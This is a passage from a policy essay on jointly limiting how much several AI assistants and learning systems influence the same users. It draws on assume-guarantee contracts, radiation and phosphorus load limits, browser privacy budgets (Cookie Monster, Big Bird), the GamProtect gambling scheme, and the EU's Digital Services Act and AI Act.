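| 0.5 | 0.8 | 5 | 7 | 2 too low |
| 1 | 0.6 | 2.5 | 4 | 1.5 too low |
| 3 | 0.3 | 1.43 | 2.71 | 1.29 too low |

A penalty just above the minimum stabilizes the group, but far from the undisturbed value. Larger penalties reduce both the shift and the prediction error, but the error is always above 1.2.

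A firm that sells accurate predictions would probably prefer to leave the penalty to its competitors. If only one of the four learners adds it, λ must be above 2. With λ = 3, outcomes settle at an average of 49. The learner with the penalty predicts 13, while the other three predict 49 and are right on average.

The reference also has to stay fixed. If each learner used its latest model as the reference, the penalty would only make its steps smaller, which slows self-reinforcing growth without stopping it. Once the learners have moved the population, they can no longer determine the undisturbed value from their current data. If they used r = 10 in place of that value, outcomes at λ = 1 would average 17.5 rather than 4.

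### Promises that depend on other promises

Engineers who build systems from separately designed parts have a similar problem. A common tool in formal verification, which means proving that a design meets its specification, is the *assume-guarantee contract*. This is a pair (A, G), where A is what a part may assume about its environment and G is what it must guarantee in return. *Pacti* (2023) gives the standard definition, under which a part implements the contract if it satisfies G in every environment that satisfies A. *Specifying and Analyzing Networked and Layered Control Systems Operating on Multiple Clocks* (2024) compares these contracts to component datasheets.

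Three learners from the running example could each adopt this contract:

- **Assumption:** only these three learners act on the users, and the other two currently predict between 0 and 10.
- **Guarantee:** if this learner's own current prediction is between 0 and 10, its next one will be too.

Each learner can keep its predictions within the agreed range by ordinary retraining, because even if all three predict 10, the average outcome is 1 + 0.3 × 30 = 10. If all three start within this range, the average outcome never moves more than 9 from its undisturbed value of 1.

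But each promise depends on the other two. *Compositional Synthesis for Linear Systems via Convex Optimization of Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (2022) calls this the circularity problem. If two firms each promise to stay in range as long as the other does, they can leave the range together without either breaking its promise. The learners avoid this problem because each promise about the next round depends only on predictions in the current one. If the first round is in range, the second is too, and so on.

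*Compositional Construction of Approximate Abstractions of Interconnected Control Systems* (2015) notes that assume-guarantee reasoning is always correct when there is no circularity, for example when influence runs only one way. For systems with feedback, it uses a small-gain condition, which is the control-theory counterpart of requiring a spectral radius below 1.

*Contract-Based Decomposition of Temporal Logic Specifications for Networked Systems under Arbitrary Partitions* (2026) defines how to combine contracts. The combined contract includes every part's guarantee but omits the assumptions that the parts already ensure for one another. For the three learners, the remaining assumptions are that they start in range and that nobody else acts on the users.

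In the same paper, one contract *refines* another if it assumes no more and guarantees no less. A regulator could use this definition to check whether the firms' combined contract refines the joint limit. A firm could also replace its model without renegotiating, as long as the new model's contract refines the old model's.

When an assumption fails, every guarantee that relied on it lapses, though others may still hold, as *Formal Control of New England 39-Bus Test System* (2023) explains for a power grid. Suppose that the three learners predict 10 and a fourth enters with a prediction of 1. Outcomes now average 10.3, so retraining would take the incumbents out of range. None of them has violated its guarantee, but the guarantees no longer keep predictions in range. Widening the range wouldn't help, because with an upper end of M, the four learners would need 1 + 1.2M to be at most M, which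 is impossible for any positive M.

A contract can include a fallback that relies on weaker assumptions. For example, it could require each learner to stop retraining once outcomes average more than 10. If the three incumbents freeze their predictions at 10, the newcomer's prediction and the average outcome both settle at 14.3. The average outcome then exceeds the agreed range but stops growing. A worst-case limit on influence provides a guarantee without any assumptions about the other systems.

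### Ways to share an influence limit

Suppose five systems together may shift any user by at most 5 points. Worst-case limits add up, so any individual limits that total 5 points will keep the systems within the joint limit. The table shows some possible divisions if system A accounts for half of all use, B for a fifth, and the other three for a tenth each.

| Rule | A | B | C | D | E | Reserve |
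|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Shares by audience | 2.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Equal shares, after C sells half of its share to A | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Equal shares with a reserve | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1 |

Equal shares are simple, but a firm could double its share by offering the same assistant under two names. They also leave much of the limit unused, since most people don't use every system. In the Pew survey, the average chatbot user had used about 2.4 of seven chatbots. If the seven shared a limit of 5 points equally, together they could move that user by at most 1.7 points. But the regulator couldn't raise the shares without allowing the systems to move someone who uses all seven by more than 5 points.

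If each system's share of the limit depends on its audience, a firm gains nothing by splitting its product in two. However, a newcomer with no users gets no share, and a large audience isn't an obvious reason to let a system move each user further. If the limit applies to the population's average shift, a system with a smaller audience can move each user further for the same effect on the average. Moving everyone 1 point shifts the average by 1 point, as does moving a tenth of the population 10 points.

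Trading lets a firm that needs little influence sell part of its share. The total stays at 5, but the highest bidders may be the firms that profit most from persuasion, and one of them could buy the whole limit. Trade also needs an exchange rate. In the running example, coefficients trade one for one because stability depends only on their sum. For the two mapping firms, with the weights used above, an effect on the large firm counts 4.5 times as much as an equal effect on the small one.

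Without a reserve, adding a sixth system would reduce the other five systems' shares from 1 point each to 0.83. With 1 point in reserve, the sixth can get 0.8 like the others, leaving only 0.2 for the next one. A reserve large enough for stability may still be too small to limit influence. For example, three learners with c = 0.3 each leave a reserve of 0.1 below the limit of 1, but adding a fourth with c = 0.05 would raise the resting outcome from 10 to 20.

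The shares could be larger if the systems' pushes were independent. Five independent pushes with a typical size of δ have a typical sum of √5 × δ, so each system could push by 2.2 points instead of 1 and the typical joint push would be 5 points. Some joint pushes would be larger. If each system pushes 2.2 points up or down with equal probability on each topic, the joint push exceeds 5 points on three topics in eight. On one topic in sixteen, all five push in the same direction and move the user by 11 points.

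The systems' pushes may be correlated. With a correlation of 0.6, the typical joint push would be 9.2 points. The correlation can rise later, for instance if several firms start to license the same model, so a regulator that relied on independence would have to keep measuring the correlation.

### Radiation doses from several sources

Radiation protection already combines a limit for the person with a lower limit for each source. The main recommendations of the International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP, 2007) keep individual dose limits that cover all regulated sources in planned situations. For members of the public, the limit is 1 millisievert (mSv) a year, according to Radiopaedia's *Dose limits*. A higher dose in one year is acceptable if the five-year average stays within 1 mSv a year. The limit excludes medical exposure, so it doesn't cover a person's total dose.

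A *dose constraint* restricts the dose from a single source. While ICRP was preparing its recommendations, Nuclear Engineering International reported that the commission was moving towards a constraint of 1 mSv a year for the public, after earlier proposals for 0.3 mSv. In its consultation draft, ICRP presented such figures as maximum values for a single dominant source and expected national authorities to choose lower ones, though probably not as much as ten times lower.

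At 0.3 mSv each, three sources could give a person 0.9 mSv, which is within the limit, but four could give 1.2 mSv, which exceeds it. The source constraints therefore don't guarantee that people stay within the personal limit unless few of them receive large doses from several sources. That may be a reasonable assumption for nuclear plants, but many people use several assistants.

According to Nuclear Engineering International, the International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP) had planned to focus on individual sources because limits on the dose from all sources were of less practical use. But its final recommendations kept both restrictions on individual sources and limits on the total dose. Regulators don't have to measure everybody's dose to check compliance with the public limit. The International Atomic Energy Agency's guidance *Radiation Protection of the Public and the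 Environment* uses a *representative person* instead. To check a joint limit on influence, a regulator might choose someone who regularly uses several assistants.

### Phosphorus in Lake Erie

The United States divides limits on water pollution more explicitly. Under the Clean Water Act, states calculate a *total maximum daily load* (TMDL) for each polluted water body, the most of a pollutant that it can receive and still meet quality standards. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) reviews the result. EPA's *Overview of Total Maximum Daily Loads (TMDLs)* gives the formula

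TMDL = ΣWLA + ΣLA + MOS.

WLA is the share allocated to point sources such as sewage plants, LA is the share allocated to diffuse sources such as farm runoff and to natural background, and MOS is a margin of safety.

Ohio used this method for the Maumee River, which carries phosphorus into western Lake Erie and feeds toxic algal blooms there. EPA's *Maumee Watershed Nutrient TMDL FAQs* (2023) gives a limit of 914.4 metric tons of phosphorus each spring, from March to July. The river carried 1,503.6 tons in spring 2008, according to EPA's *Decision Document for the Maumee Watershed Nutrient TMDL* (2023), which also explains how Ohio divided the limit:

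| Part of the limit | Metric tons per spring |
|---|---|
| Ohio's existing point and diffuse sources | 656.8 |
| Estimated load from Indiana and Michigan | 228.7 |
| Safety margin of 3% | 27.4 |
| Reserve for new or expanding dischargers | 1.5 |
| Total | 914.4 |

Ohio calculated the other parts of the pollution limit first and left the remainder to diffuse sources. It gave large livestock operations an allocation of zero for their production areas, which are not allowed to discharge. A joint limit on influence could similarly give some methods, such as deception, no share.

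The reserve is less than 0.2% of the total. Wisconsin's rules include a reserve in the definition of the total load and define *reserve capacity* as the part kept for new or expanding point sources.

Ohio's plan also resembles an assume-guarantee contract. It allots 228.7 tons to Indiana and Michigan on the assumption that both states cut their phosphorus in the same proportion as the whole watershed, but Ohio can't require them to. If they stayed at their estimated 2008 level of about 376 tons, they would exceed their share by 147 tons, more than five times the safety margin. Many of Ohio's own cuts are also voluntary. Point sources must comply with permits, but most of the phosphorus comes from diffuse sources, and EPA acknowledges that the plan depends on landowners choosing to take part.

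The plan limits total phosphorus, although dissolved phosphorus affects algae most directly. The dissolved form changes as it moves through the watershed, which makes it harder to model. A regulator of influence might likewise have to limit the number of messages instead of their effect on opinions.

Ohio EPA's *Maumee Watershed Nutrient TMDL 2024 Biennial Report* (2024) states that blooms still occur every summer. The report came out only a year after the plan was approved, and old phosphorus in the soil will delay any improvement, so it is too early to judge the plan by its results.

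### What is missing for influence

Both precedents have an agreed unit, so a regulator can add millisieverts from two sources or tons of phosphorus from two farms, but influence has no such unit. Opposing influences on a user can also cancel each other, unlike phosphorus from two farms.

Both also have ways to measure or estimate the total. A gauge at Waterville, Ohio, measures the phosphorus from nearly the whole Maumee watershed, even if nobody knows how much each farm contributed. No comparable instrument exists for influence, because a survey can record a user's current opinion but not the one they would have held without the systems.

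The effect of a message also depends on the person who reads it and on the advice that other assistants give them. A firm with a share of 1 point therefore can't tell from the message alone whether it has kept within its share. It would have to test the message on different kinds of users and in combination with other systems, or send so few messages that the effect on even the most receptive user would stay within the limit.

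## Who could keep the joint account

An *account holder* would record how much influence all the learners together have had on a person, and could refuse more.

A joint account could be less wasteful than worst-case limits, which must allow for anything the other systems might do. If the account holder knows what a user has already read, it can attribute to each system only the shift that system adds. For example, when two feeds carry the same story, it attributes the whole shift to the first feed and none to the second. If the account holder estimates each step correctly, these amounts add up to the joint shift. However, the split depends on the order in which the systems reach the user. If a user is convinced only when two assistants agree, the account holder attributes nothing to the first assistant and the whole shift to the second.

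### What an account holder needs

Whoever keeps the joint account has to see what every system shows the user. If the recorded systems cause only 70% of the influence on someone, a limit of 5 points on their recorded influence permits a total shift of about 7.1 points.

Whoever keeps the joint account also has to recognise the same person across assistants and devices. Someone who uses one assistant on a phone and another on a laptop may look like two people, each with a full allowance.

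Whoever keeps the joint account needs a common unit to add up the charges. To enforce a limit, the keeper also needs the power to refuse charges, since otherwise it can only report that a user has passed the limit.

Four arrangements are possible, if we include having no account at all:

| Who keeps the account | Sees all exposures? | Recognises the person? | Has a common unit? | Can refuse? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
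| The user's device or agent | Only those that pass through it | On one device | Needs estimates from outside | Yes, for what passes through it |
| An industry body | Only its members' | If members verify identity | If members agree on one | While members cooperate |
| A public authority | If firms must report them | If firms must use a common identifier | Can prescribe one | Yes, with legal powers |
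| Nobody | No | No need to | Needed to set the shares | No, each firm limits itself |

### Filters and odometers

Privacy researchers already have ways to keep a running total of privacy loss. *Privacy Odometers and Filters* (Rogers, Roth and colleagues, 2016) defines two of them. A *privacy filter* blocks any request that would take the total above a set limit, while a *privacy odometer* only reports the total so far.

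In the simplest version, a filter and an odometer both add up the ε of each request. Suppose the limit is 1 and an analyst makes requests of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.3. The filter allows the first two and blocks the third. The odometer allows all three and records a total of 1.1.

These totals remain valid even if the analyst chooses each request after seeing the earlier answers. *DDUO* (2021), which presents a tool for checking the privacy of programs, notes that allowing this does not weaken the bound when the total is a simple sum. Tighter ways of combining privacy losses give slightly weaker bounds when the analyst can adapt requests than when the requests are fixed in advance.

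An influence odometer could show users how far their assistants had moved them and let them decide how to respond, but enforcing a joint limit would require a filter.

### Cookie Monster: a budget in the browser

The closest technical model comes from advertising. Advertisers have usually tracked people across websites to learn which ads lead to purchases. *Cookie Monster* (Tholoniat, Kostopoulou and colleagues, 2024) describes a system in which the browser keeps the records and limits what each advertiser can learn from them.

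Their fictional example follows a user, Ann, who sees Nike ads on a news site and later buys a pair of shoes for $70:

1. Ann's browser stores each ad she sees on her device, sorted by the period in which she saw it, such as a week.
2. When she buys the shoes, Nike asks the browser for a report on the ads that preceded the purchase, and states the ε it wants to spend.
3. The browser calculates a charge for each week and tries to deduct it from Nike's budget for that week. If the budget is too low, the browser ignores that week's ads.
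4. The browser sends an encrypted report. An aggregation service combines it with reports from many other people, adds noise, and gives Nike only the totals.

A report uses more of Ann's privacy budget the more her data can affect the result. The noise has to hide purchases of up to $100, the highest price of the shoes, but Ann's purchase can change the total by at most $70, so she loses only 70% of the stated ε. If Nike asks for an ε of 0.2, the report uses 0.14, and a weekly budget of 1 covers seven such reports. A report uses none of the budget for a week in which Ann saw no relevant ads.

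Suppose Ann saw Nike ads in weeks 1 and 2, but Nike has already used up its budget for week 1. The report then credits the whole $70 to the week 2 ad and puts an empty value where the week 1 ad would have been. Nike can't tell whether its budget ran out or Ann saw no Nike ads that week. The browser has to hide the difference because the remaining budget depends on what Ann saw, so disclosing it would reveal something about her.

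The empty values also distort the results, because ads from weeks with no budget left are missing from the totals. Tholoniat and colleagues let advertisers request an estimate of how many reports this could have affected, but the estimate also uses some of the budget.

A budget lasts much longer when the system deducts only for data people contribute. In a test on synthetic data with 16 million users, an advertiser requested 80 totals. Cookie Monster answered all 80, while a central account that deducted for the whole population each time could answer only three. Cookie Monster's average deduction was up to 206 times smaller than that of a browser-based system without its methods for reducing deductions. On a sample of real advertising data from the company Criteo, Cookie Monster's errors stayed within the central account's range for up to 96% of requests.

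The prototype, which Tholoniat and colleagues built into Chrome, also has a dashboard that shows users how much privacy they have lost to each site. The prototype therefore tracks privacy loss for users (an odometer) and limits what advertisers can learn (a filter).

### Why separate budgets aren't enough

Cookie Monster limits each system separately by giving each advertiser its own privacy budget on every device. If ten advertisers with budgets of 1 pool their results, they can cause a privacy loss of up to 10. Designers knew about that risk, but Tholoniat, Chen and colleagues (2025) prove in *Big Bird* that an advertiser can exceed its own limit even if no advertisers pool their results.

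One cause is feedback. Suppose a shoe shop and a hat shop bid to show ads to Ann, and each bases its bids on its earlier measurements. The shoe shop's results then affect which ad Ann sees, and that ad becomes part of the data the hat shop measures next. The hat shop thus learns something from its competitor's measurements without seeing them. In the worst case, the excess privacy loss grows in proportion to the number of other advertisers. The original proof for Cookie Monster did not account for this because it assumed a fixed dataset, much as the single-learner theorem assumes nobody else changes the data.

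Adding a shared limit on top of the separate budgets creates another leak. Suppose many advertisers ask a first question and ask a second only if the first count is high. They are then more likely to exhaust the shared limit when the count is high, so a newcomer whose request is refused can guess that the count was high without receiving any data.

The separate guarantees would hold if every advertiser measured entirely separate data and no shared limit ever blocked a request. Tholoniat and colleagues consider this unachievable in practice, so they rely on a *global budget* for privacy, a single filter that every advertiser's requests draw on. This filter limits what all the advertisers learn together, so it also covers the leaks between them. The separate budgets remain only to stop one advertiser from using too much.

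### Protecting the shared budget

A global budget is easy to sabotage. Suppose the budget is 8 and each advertiser can use up to 1. A malicious site can register eight extra web addresses, redirect a visitor through all of them, and have each one request a report. That single visit uses up the visitor's entire budget, and honest advertisers then receive only empty reports.

Big Bird addresses this by using the fact that an honest measurement involves at least two sites, one where the person sees an ad and another where they later buy something. It gives each site a quota in both roles, and allows a single user action, such as a click, to bring in only two or three new sites. A limit on the number of requests wouldn't work well, since many honest requests use no privacy budget.

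The browser deducts each charge from every allowance that applies. Suppose Ann sees an ad on a news site and then buys from a shoe shop. The shop and its advertising agency each request a report, at a cost of 0.1:

| Allowance | Before | After both reports |
|---|---|---|
| Shoe shop's own budget | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Agency's own budget | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| News site's quota for showing ads | 2 | 1.8 |
| Shoe shop's quota for purchases | 0.75 | 0.55 |
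| Global budget | 4 | 3.8 |

If any of these allowances is too low, the browser deducts nothing and leaves that week's ads out of the report. An attacker that includes one site whose allowance is used up therefore wastes its whole request.

In the experiments, the global budget was 8, a site's quota was 2 for showing ads and 1 for purchases, and each user action could bring in two new sites. To empty the global budget, an attacker would need eight sites posing as shops, which would take at least four actions by the same user. The attacker could register web addresses cheaply, but it would be harder to persuade real people to keep visiting.

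Tholoniat and colleagues tested this by adding simulated attacks to real Criteo traffic. The attacker controlled 25 fake sites and had access to the visitors of the ten busiest real ones. The table gives the median error in honest advertisers' measurements:

| Design | No attack | Attacker that guesses which quotas remain | Attacker that knows every quota |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global budget without quotas | 5.2% | about 48% | about 48% |
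| Global budget with quotas | 5.2% | 5.4% | 28.6% |

A real attacker would probably fall between the two. The quotas also have to be the right size. When the quota for showing ads was 0.5, honest sites used it up and the median error rose to 14% without any attack. When it was 5, the guessing attacker could raise the error to about 20%.

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which develops web standards, has adopted both Cookie Monster's accounting and Big Bird's quotas in a draft standard that was in wide review as of August 2026. Two of the Big Bird paper's authors edit the standard, so the W3C's decision to adopt the quotas is not entirely independent support for them, although the changes went through its public process.

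### From privacy loss to influence

A browser can calculate the exact privacy loss because it is given the noise level and the maximum amount a purchase can change the total. A device that keeps an influence account would instead have to estimate how much a message will influence a particular user, given what that user has already read.

Errors in the estimates matter less if they are independent. Suppose the device records an effect of 0.2 points for each of 25 messages, for a total of 5. If each estimate is typically off by 0.2 points in a random direction, the total is typically off by only 1 point. But if every estimate is half the true effect, the user has moved by 10 points and the total is off by 5. Large trials could correct this kind of shared error, at least for the combinations of systems that the participants used.

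Whoever kept the account would also need to allow for fading, and using the wrong rate would make the account inaccurate. If the keeper assumed that a tenth of the user's displacement faded each week when only a twentieth did, the account could show a steady 5 points while the user ended up 10 points from where they would otherwise be.

Refusal would be more disruptive here than in advertising. Ann doesn't notice when her browser sends Nike an empty report, but she would notice if her device withheld an answer she had asked for. The answer might also be correct and important. An account that measures only how far opinions move counts good evidence the same as a manipulative message with an equal effect. A milder response, such as a warning or an opposing argument, would make the device another influence on the user.

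A refusal could also reveal information, as a refused request under a shared limit can. If an assistant learns that a device has blocked its recommendation, it can infer that other systems have recently influenced this user a lot, which might identify someone who is easy to persuade. Empty reports hide the state of the budget from an advertiser, but a refusal is harder to hide from an assistant, which can often tell from the user's next message whether its answer arrived.

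Similar sabotage would also be possible here. During an election, one side could use up a voter's allowance on trivial matters, leaving too little for the other side's arguments. Quotas for each system would limit this, and the device could let a system draw on the allowance only in conversations the user started.

The best argument for keeping the account on a person's device is that the record never has to leave it, so no company or government needs a list of everything that has influenced them. But a device can record only what passes through it. Advertising measurement works because every report has to go through the browser, whereas a phone can't record what an assistant said on a work computer, or what a friend passed on from another assistant. As with privacy budgets, each device would start with its own allowance, so a person with two devices could be influenced by twice the limit.

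The device maker may also sell an assistant, and could count competitors' messages more heavily than its own. An AI agent that reads every message on the user's behalf could probably judge their effects better than fixed rules could. But the agent would also talk to the user, so someone would have to track its influence too.

### GamProtect: warnings shared by competitors

British gambling operators have built a scheme that lets competitors jointly protect customers they share. Online gamblers have three accounts on average, according to Wiggin's *Gambling Commission publishes update on the Single Customer View industry challenge*, so an operator often sees only part of a customer's gambling. In February 2020, the Gambling Commission, which regulates the industry, challenged operators to develop a *single customer view* across companies.

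The industry's trade body, the Betting and Gaming Council, worked on the design with the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator. The ICO's *Regulatory Sandbox Final Report* (2023) lists three possible versions:

- If a customer excluded themselves from one operator, all the others would exclude them too.
- If one operator closed a customer's account because they had disclosed a gambling problem, the others would do the same.
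- Operators would score customers on agreed signs of harm and share the details of those at high risk.

They gave priority to the second version, which became GamProtect. It starts when a customer tells an operator, for example, that they are addicted or seeking treatment. The operator closes the account and shares the customer's name, date of birth, postcode, email address and phone number. Every other member checks for a matching customer and closes that account as well, for five years. Each operator that closes an account emails the customer to explain. Under the design the ICO reviewed, the other operators don't learn what the customer said.

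The operators are jointly responsible for the data. The organisation behind GAMSTOP, a national self-exclusion service, does the matching on their instructions. It is an independent non-profit body, according to the Betting and Gaming Council's *GAMSTOP to operate ‘Single Customer View’ trial*.

Data protection took up much of the design work. The trade body argued that the shared details were not health data, since operators could add people for various reasons. The ICO disagreed, because being on the list implies that someone can't control their gambling, and operators act on that implication. It accepted that the operators could probably justify the sharing by their interest in protecting customers, together with a legal provision for safeguarding people at risk. But it found that they hadn't justified how long they would keep the data. It suggested encrypted matching as a later improvement,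 because this could let operators find the customers they have in common while revealing less about everyone else.

The ICO ended its involvement before any test with live data, partly because the operators still had risks to fix. The operators later told the ICO they had fixed them, but the ICO didn't check again.

The trial began in April 2023 with four large operators, Flutter, Entain, bet365 and William Hill, according to Racing Post's *New scheme to prevent gambling-related harm*. In September 2024, the Gambling Commission announced that members had flagged 5,527 customers and that at least one other operator had found a match for 88% of them, according to the trade publication Payment Expert's *Why Britain’s gambling operators share health data between rivals but not fraud* (2026). If only the operator that flagged each customer had closed their account, about 4,860 people would still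 have had an account with another member.

These figures don't show that people gambled less, since someone excluded by every member can still move to an operator outside the scheme. The Gambling Commission's *GamProtect*, a reply to a freedom of information request, reports that 12,778 people were registered with the scheme on 20 March 2026. The Commission has no count of the attempts the system has blocked, and it refuses to confirm or deny that it has records of registered people who were able to gamble anyway.

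Payment Expert reports that two more operators, Broadway Gaming and Betway, have joined the original four. Membership was voluntary when the scheme opened to all operators, but Vixio's *UK Licensees Encouraged To Sign Up To Single Customer View Scheme* (2024) reported that it could become compulsory if too few joined.

### What an industry body could do about influence

GamProtect meets two of the requirements in ways that assistants could not easily copy. Operators can recognise a shared customer because they must verify each customer's identity before allowing them to gamble, whereas people can use many assistants with only an email address. GamProtect also needs no common unit, because it shares a warning instead of a total. So someone who loses £500 a month with each of three operators, and never mentions a problem to any of them, does not trigger it.

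Providers of AI assistants could share warnings in the same way, perhaps about users who say they have become dangerously dependent on a chatbot. This might prevent serious harm, and the providers could agree to do it before anyone can measure influence. But it wouldn't enforce a joint limit on influence over users who are changed gradually and never say that anything is wrong.

A body that did keep running totals would have to rely on its members' reports. Cifas, a non-profit that runs a fraud database for British banks, insurers and other firms, gets its members to contribute by requiring them to file their own fraud cases if they want to use everyone else's. The same rule would work less well for influence, because a firm that reported its influence honestly would use up its own allowance, whereas a bank loses little by reporting a fraudster. The body would therefore need to audit its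 members.

Competitors may not start sharing data by themselves, even when it would be useful. Gambling operators have no shared database for payment fraud, although Payment Expert argues that data protection law would permit one. It attributes this to operators treating fraud prevention as a competitive advantage, and to payment companies that can see the whole market selling fraud scores based on what they see. Cifas and GamProtect each had an organisation that brought competitors together, and in GamProtect's case a regulator had also demanded action.

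The main danger is that members use the joint account for something else. Racing Post reports that some gamblers feared operators would use GamProtect to identify and restrict customers who win, which GamProtect's chairman denied. A record of which arguments had moved which users would be far more valuable to members than a list of closed gambling accounts. Members lose power to steer users when they compete, and the record could also help them regain it by colluding.

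### A public authority

An authority with legal powers, unlike a voluntary body, could require every large provider to report, set one unit of measurement for all of them, and punish firms that exceed the limit. It also has no product of its own to favour.

A public authority that kept an account for each person would hold a record of what citizens read, asked and came to believe. It could also use its power to refuse further influence to censor. A government could have criticism of its policies counted as a large influence and its own campaigns as a small one, and both figures would look like technical estimates. Large firms might also persuade the authority to adopt methods that suit their products. Even an honest authority would have to decide whether a reminder to get vaccinated should count as influence.

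The authority can find out whether a joint limit is working without seeing individual records. Devices could keep the accounts and send in encrypted totals, as they do in advertising measurement. Suppose 10,000 devices each report a total between 0 and 20 points, and an aggregation service adds enough noise for an ε of 0.1. The noise would typically change the average by 0.02 points. With another 0.1 of ε, the service could also count how many users had passed the limit, with a typical error of 10 people.

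The authority would then set the unit and the limit, while each device decided when to refuse. This avoids a central file on every citizen, but the authority still decides which messages count heavily toward the limit. Independent researchers could check for bias by testing whether messages from opposing sides count equally when they have the same effect.

### No account at all

Fixed shares are the simplest arrangement. If every firm stays within a worst-case limit, the joint limit holds without anyone linking a person's records or deciding case by case what that person may hear. This also leaves no central record to steal and no account keeper for a firm or government to capture.

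The main drawback of strict shares is unused allowance. If seven chatbots had equal shares, the few that an average user consults could together use only about a third of the joint limit. A joint account would let those few share all of it. Firms would care about this difference, and users would too if strict shares kept assistants from giving useful but persuasive advice. If the purpose is only to prevent harm, unused allowance may not matter much.

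A system that ignores its share is a more serious problem. An eighth chatbot, run from abroad or on a user's own computer, would add its full effect to that of the other seven, and nobody would be keeping a total that could reveal it. Joint accounts have a similar gap because they omit any system that isn't monitored.

Enforcement can widen the gap by sending people to systems it doesn't cover. Other apps replaced 57% of lost Instagram time. If unmonitored assistants replaced blocked influence at the same rate, a filter that blocked 1 point of influence would prevent only 0.43 points.

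## What present law requires, and of whom

As of October 2026, none of the main laws on platforms and AI in the European Union or the United States expressly requires anyone to assess how much several systems together influence the same people. Most duties fall on individual firms, which assess their own services or models. A few provisions allow an authority to examine several firms at once, and EU regulators must publish a yearly report on the largest platforms, though it need not estimate their combined influence.

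### Risk assessments under the Digital Services Act

The European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022) places its strictest duties on online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. Article 34 requires each provider to assess the systemic risks "stemming from the design or functioning of their service" or from its use. Providers must do this every year and before launching a feature likely to have a critical impact on those risks. The risks include illegal content and harm to elections, fundamental rights, minors and users' well-being. Article 35 requires each provider to take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against the risks it finds.

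This wording doesn't exclude joint effects. If a user changes their mind only when two assistants agree, the change stems partly from the use of each, so one could argue that both providers should assess it. But the Act doesn't expressly require this, and to assess the change, each provider would need to know what the other assistant had told the user.

The threshold also applies to each service separately. If six assistants all had the same 40 million EU users, none of the six would reach it.

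Article 35(2) comes closer to a joint assessment. It requires the European Board for Digital Services, which brings together the national regulators, to publish a yearly report with the European Commission on the most prominent and recurrent systemic risks. A recurrent risk is one that appears repeatedly, for example on many services, whereas a joint effect is one that several services cause together. In the earlier case of three assistants that convince a user whenever any two agree, each provider could truthfully report no effect, so the Board would find no risk in their assessments.

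### What the latest report says about several services

The European Board for Digital Services (2026) published its second yearly report in July, drawing on risk assessments from 23 platforms and two search engines. The report mentions effects that span services, including coordinated accounts that spread disinformation on several platforms and groups that harass people across them. Some providers share data with other platforms to detect such campaigns. A German association of counselling centres complains that risk assessments often consider only what happens on the platform itself, while abusers use whatever technology they can to extend existing abuse.

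In all these cases, someone deliberately works across services. Joint influence can also arise without a coordinator, but the report contains no estimate of such influence.

The Board writes that risk factors should be considered in combination, and it reports civil society groups' concern that design features which are harmless alone may cause problems together. However, it applies this idea to the features of a single service. One assessment it quotes, from the fashion retailer Zalando, describes a feedback loop. The more people use the service, the better it can personalise what they see, which may repeatedly expose them to the same beauty standards. This loop involves only Zalando, although its customers may also use Instagram.

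Screen time would be the easiest place to start, because minutes can be added up, unlike most measures of influence, and many phones already count them across apps. The report treats compulsive use as a prominent risk and lists time limits among the measures providers have taken, though it warns that such tools may not work. If a teenager sets a daily limit of one hour in each of four apps, the limits together allow four hours a day.

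The report also cites Democracy Reporting International, a non-profit organisation, which told the Board that multiple chatbots had given false or misleading information about candidates and voting rules, and that none consistently directed users to official sources. To assess the chatbots' joint influence, we would also need to know how often they made the same mistake.

Under Article 45(2) of the Act, if a significant systemic risk concerns several very large services, the Commission may also invite their providers to draw up a code of conduct with specific measures and regular reporting. The code on disinformation, which became part of the Act's framework in July 2025, already works roughly like this. A code on joint influence therefore seems legally possible, but the Commission has no duty to propose one and providers have no duty to sign.

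### ChatGPT as a search engine

On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine (European Commission, *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). It is the first AI chatbot to receive such a designation. OpenAI had reported about 159.1 million monthly EU users of ChatGPT's search function, more than three times the threshold for designation (Search Engine Journal, *ChatGPT Is Now A "Very Large Online Search Engine" In The EU*).

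Business Standard's *EU classifies ChatGPT as 'Very Large Online Search Engine' under DSA* reports that the Commission reasoned that ChatGPT is a hybrid service, because it answers users' prompts and can search the web to do so. The same reasoning could apply to other assistants that search the web and have enough users. Mondaq's *When A Chatbot Becomes A Search Engine* advises such services to start preparing their risk assessments now.

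It is less clear how much of ChatGPT the new duties cover. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, write that the duties apply to its search function, which only part of its audience uses. They expect the Commission's supervision to settle many of the open questions in the coming months. A user who asks for advice on a divorce or an investment may get an answer without a web search, and that advice could influence them more than a list of links would.

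OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply, so regulators don't yet have a risk assessment of ChatGPT under these rules. That assessment will cover only ChatGPT. If a user asks ChatGPT and then an undesignated assistant the same question, Article 34 doesn't require any provider to assess the second answer or the effect of getting both.

### Manipulation under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act is a separate law, and Article 5(1)(a) has banned certain manipulative AI systems since February 2025. The ban applies if four conditions hold:

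1. The system uses subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
2. These techniques materially distort people's behaviour, or aim to, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
3. As a result, someone takes a decision that they would not otherwise have taken.
4. The decision causes significant harm to that person or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

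A recital, a passage that helps courts interpret the law, describes significant harm mainly as important damage to physical health, psychological health or financial interests. A changed political opinion alone does not clearly qualify.

The ban concerns *an* AI system, so an authority has to trace the harm to a particular one. It can do this for some joint effects. Suppose two assistants both use deception, and a user puts their savings into a bad investment only because both recommend it. The third condition holds for each assistant, because the user would have kept the money without its recommendation. If either recommendation alone would have been enough, each provider could argue that the user would have invested anyway. But each system would still be likely to cause the harm on its own, which should satisfy the fourth condition.

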